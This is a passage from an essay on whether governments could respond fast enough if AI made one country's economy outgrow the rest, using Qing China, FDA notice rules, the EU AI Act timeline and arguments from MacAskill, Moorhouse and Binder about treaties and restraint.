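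China's experience complicates this advice. The Qing emperor had more power to change policy than almost any modern leader. Power in Japan before 1868 was relatively decentralised, yet Japan responded sooner. Ma's explanation is that a ruler who silences critics is less likely to hear that something is wrong. Concentrated power may therefore help a government decide faster while making it slower to notice a problem.

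Hanson also thinks governments must be able to commit to their changes, since nobody will build an industry on a rule that may soon be reversed. This conflicts somewhat with flexibility because, as a commenter on his post observed, keeping a change in place eventually becomes another form of inflexibility.

### Noticing sooner

One reason to expect faster responses than in the past is that a wide growth gap would be hard to miss. Between 1820 and 1870, China and India's combined share of world output fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year, and nobody measured world output at the time. With a growth gap of 50 percentage points, a country that produced half of world output would see its share fall by 12 percentage points in the first year, and the change would appear in its trade and production figures within months.

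However, the gap might widen slowly at first. In the earlier example of two isolated economies whose growth keeps accelerating, the smaller one's share falls from 33% to 25% in the first five years, then to 5% in the next four and a half. A government that waited for a dramatic loss before responding would miss the period when it had the most time to act.

People can also see a loss and disagree about what it means, as Qing officials did after 1842. AI could help by forecasting the consequences of different policies, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials might get conflicting advice from different AI systems and find it hard to judge between them. Some might become more suspicious of any argument from AI, even a correct one.

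### What AI can shorten

AI could speed up government paperwork. It can draft laws, analyse consultation responses and process applications much faster than officials can. Governments can also order their staff to move faster. In January 2026, the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release (Enow, *The 30-Day problem*). But *The AI Adoption Gap* finds that the US federal government lags the private sector in using AI and that its civilian departments are especially slow. Rules on procurement and data privacy could keep officials from using the best systems when they need them.

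Other steps take time for reasons that AI doesn't remove. The table shows how much a follower with 50% of world output would lose during each. The two years for a treaty are only an illustration.

| Step | Could AI shorten it? | Loss at a gap of 20 points (percentage points) | Loss at 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days' public notice of a meeting | No, but lawmakers could | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One-year grace period before a law applies | Partly, by helping companies comply | 5 | 12 |
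| Two years of treaty negotiations | Partly | 10 | 23 |
| Four-year term of office | No | 19 | 38 |
| Four years to double the electricity supply | Partly, with robots | 19 | 38 |

The notice period comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. Its committee met to consider Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may have been one reason for the delay. A single delay of that length would reduce a country's share only slightly, even with a 50-point gap. Terms of office matter much more. Voters who chose a government just before the gap opened might not be able to replace it until their country had lost most of its share, unless their constitution allowed an early election.

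It is harder to say whether AI would speed up treaties. Deals often fail because the two sides would have no good way to check whether each is keeping its promises. AI could help with that, and could find terms that suit both sides. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent AI would dramatically shorten every negotiation, because people would still have to agree.

Binder's estimate of four years for electricity is for the United States and starts when AI can do all human work. At that point the country still has to build most of its robots and automated factories. Construction delays slow both the leader and the follower, so at first they keep the gap below 50 points. But a follower that started late would still be waiting for its power plants after the leader had built its own.

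If AI speeds up only some steps, the others soon take up most of the total time. The AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, followed by two one-year waits. If AI had made the first part ten times faster and left the waits unchanged, the process would have taken 28 months instead of 63. At a gap of 50 points, the follower would have kept 24% of world output instead of 7%, but would still have lost more than half of its share. To reduce that loss further, lawmakers would have to shorten the waits too, which would leave companies and regulators less prepared.

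Governments could also do some of the slow work in advance, such as agreeing on which powers to use if growth suddenly diverged, or training officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend this kind of preparation, but it is hard because many of the decisions would concern technologies nobody has yet imagined.

### Restraining a leader early

Followers might not have to match the leader's speed if they could slow it down. If the leader has 25% of world output, its rivals together produce three times as much and could refuse to sell it equipment or threaten to close their markets. They would have to agree to do this while they still produced more than the leader. With a growth gap of 20 percentage points, the leader would reach half of world output in about five and a half years, and with a gap of 50 points, in 2.2 years. EU governments and the European Parliament needed more than 2.2 years to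 agree on the text of the AI Act. In its study of AI competition, RAND warns of a point after which rivals can no longer catch up through policy changes or market competition alone.

The eventual leader might even accept limits if it agreed to them before knowing it would lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise in advance that whichever won the race to superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But once one country had won, it would have no reason to make such a deal. This weakens the hope that rapid change would prompt governments to act, because a gap wide enough to alarm the followers would also show the leader that it was winning.

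Binder doubts that restraint would last. If one American state banned robots, factories would move to the next. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing it. Binder predicts that someone would break the agreement because the reward would be enormous.

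Binder's argument is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban. He treats delays of a few years as unimportant because nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but such a delay matters a great deal if it affects only one side. By his own calculation, a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rival. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

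How quickly an agreement would break down depends partly on who broke it. Suppose a country with 5% of world output began doubling its output every year while everyone else stood still. It would have 17% of world output after two years and half after a little more than four. The other countries would have time to stop it or to start automating too. If they automated, restraint would fail, as Binder expects, but they would not necessarily fall far behind. A country that started with 25% would reach half of world output in 19 months.
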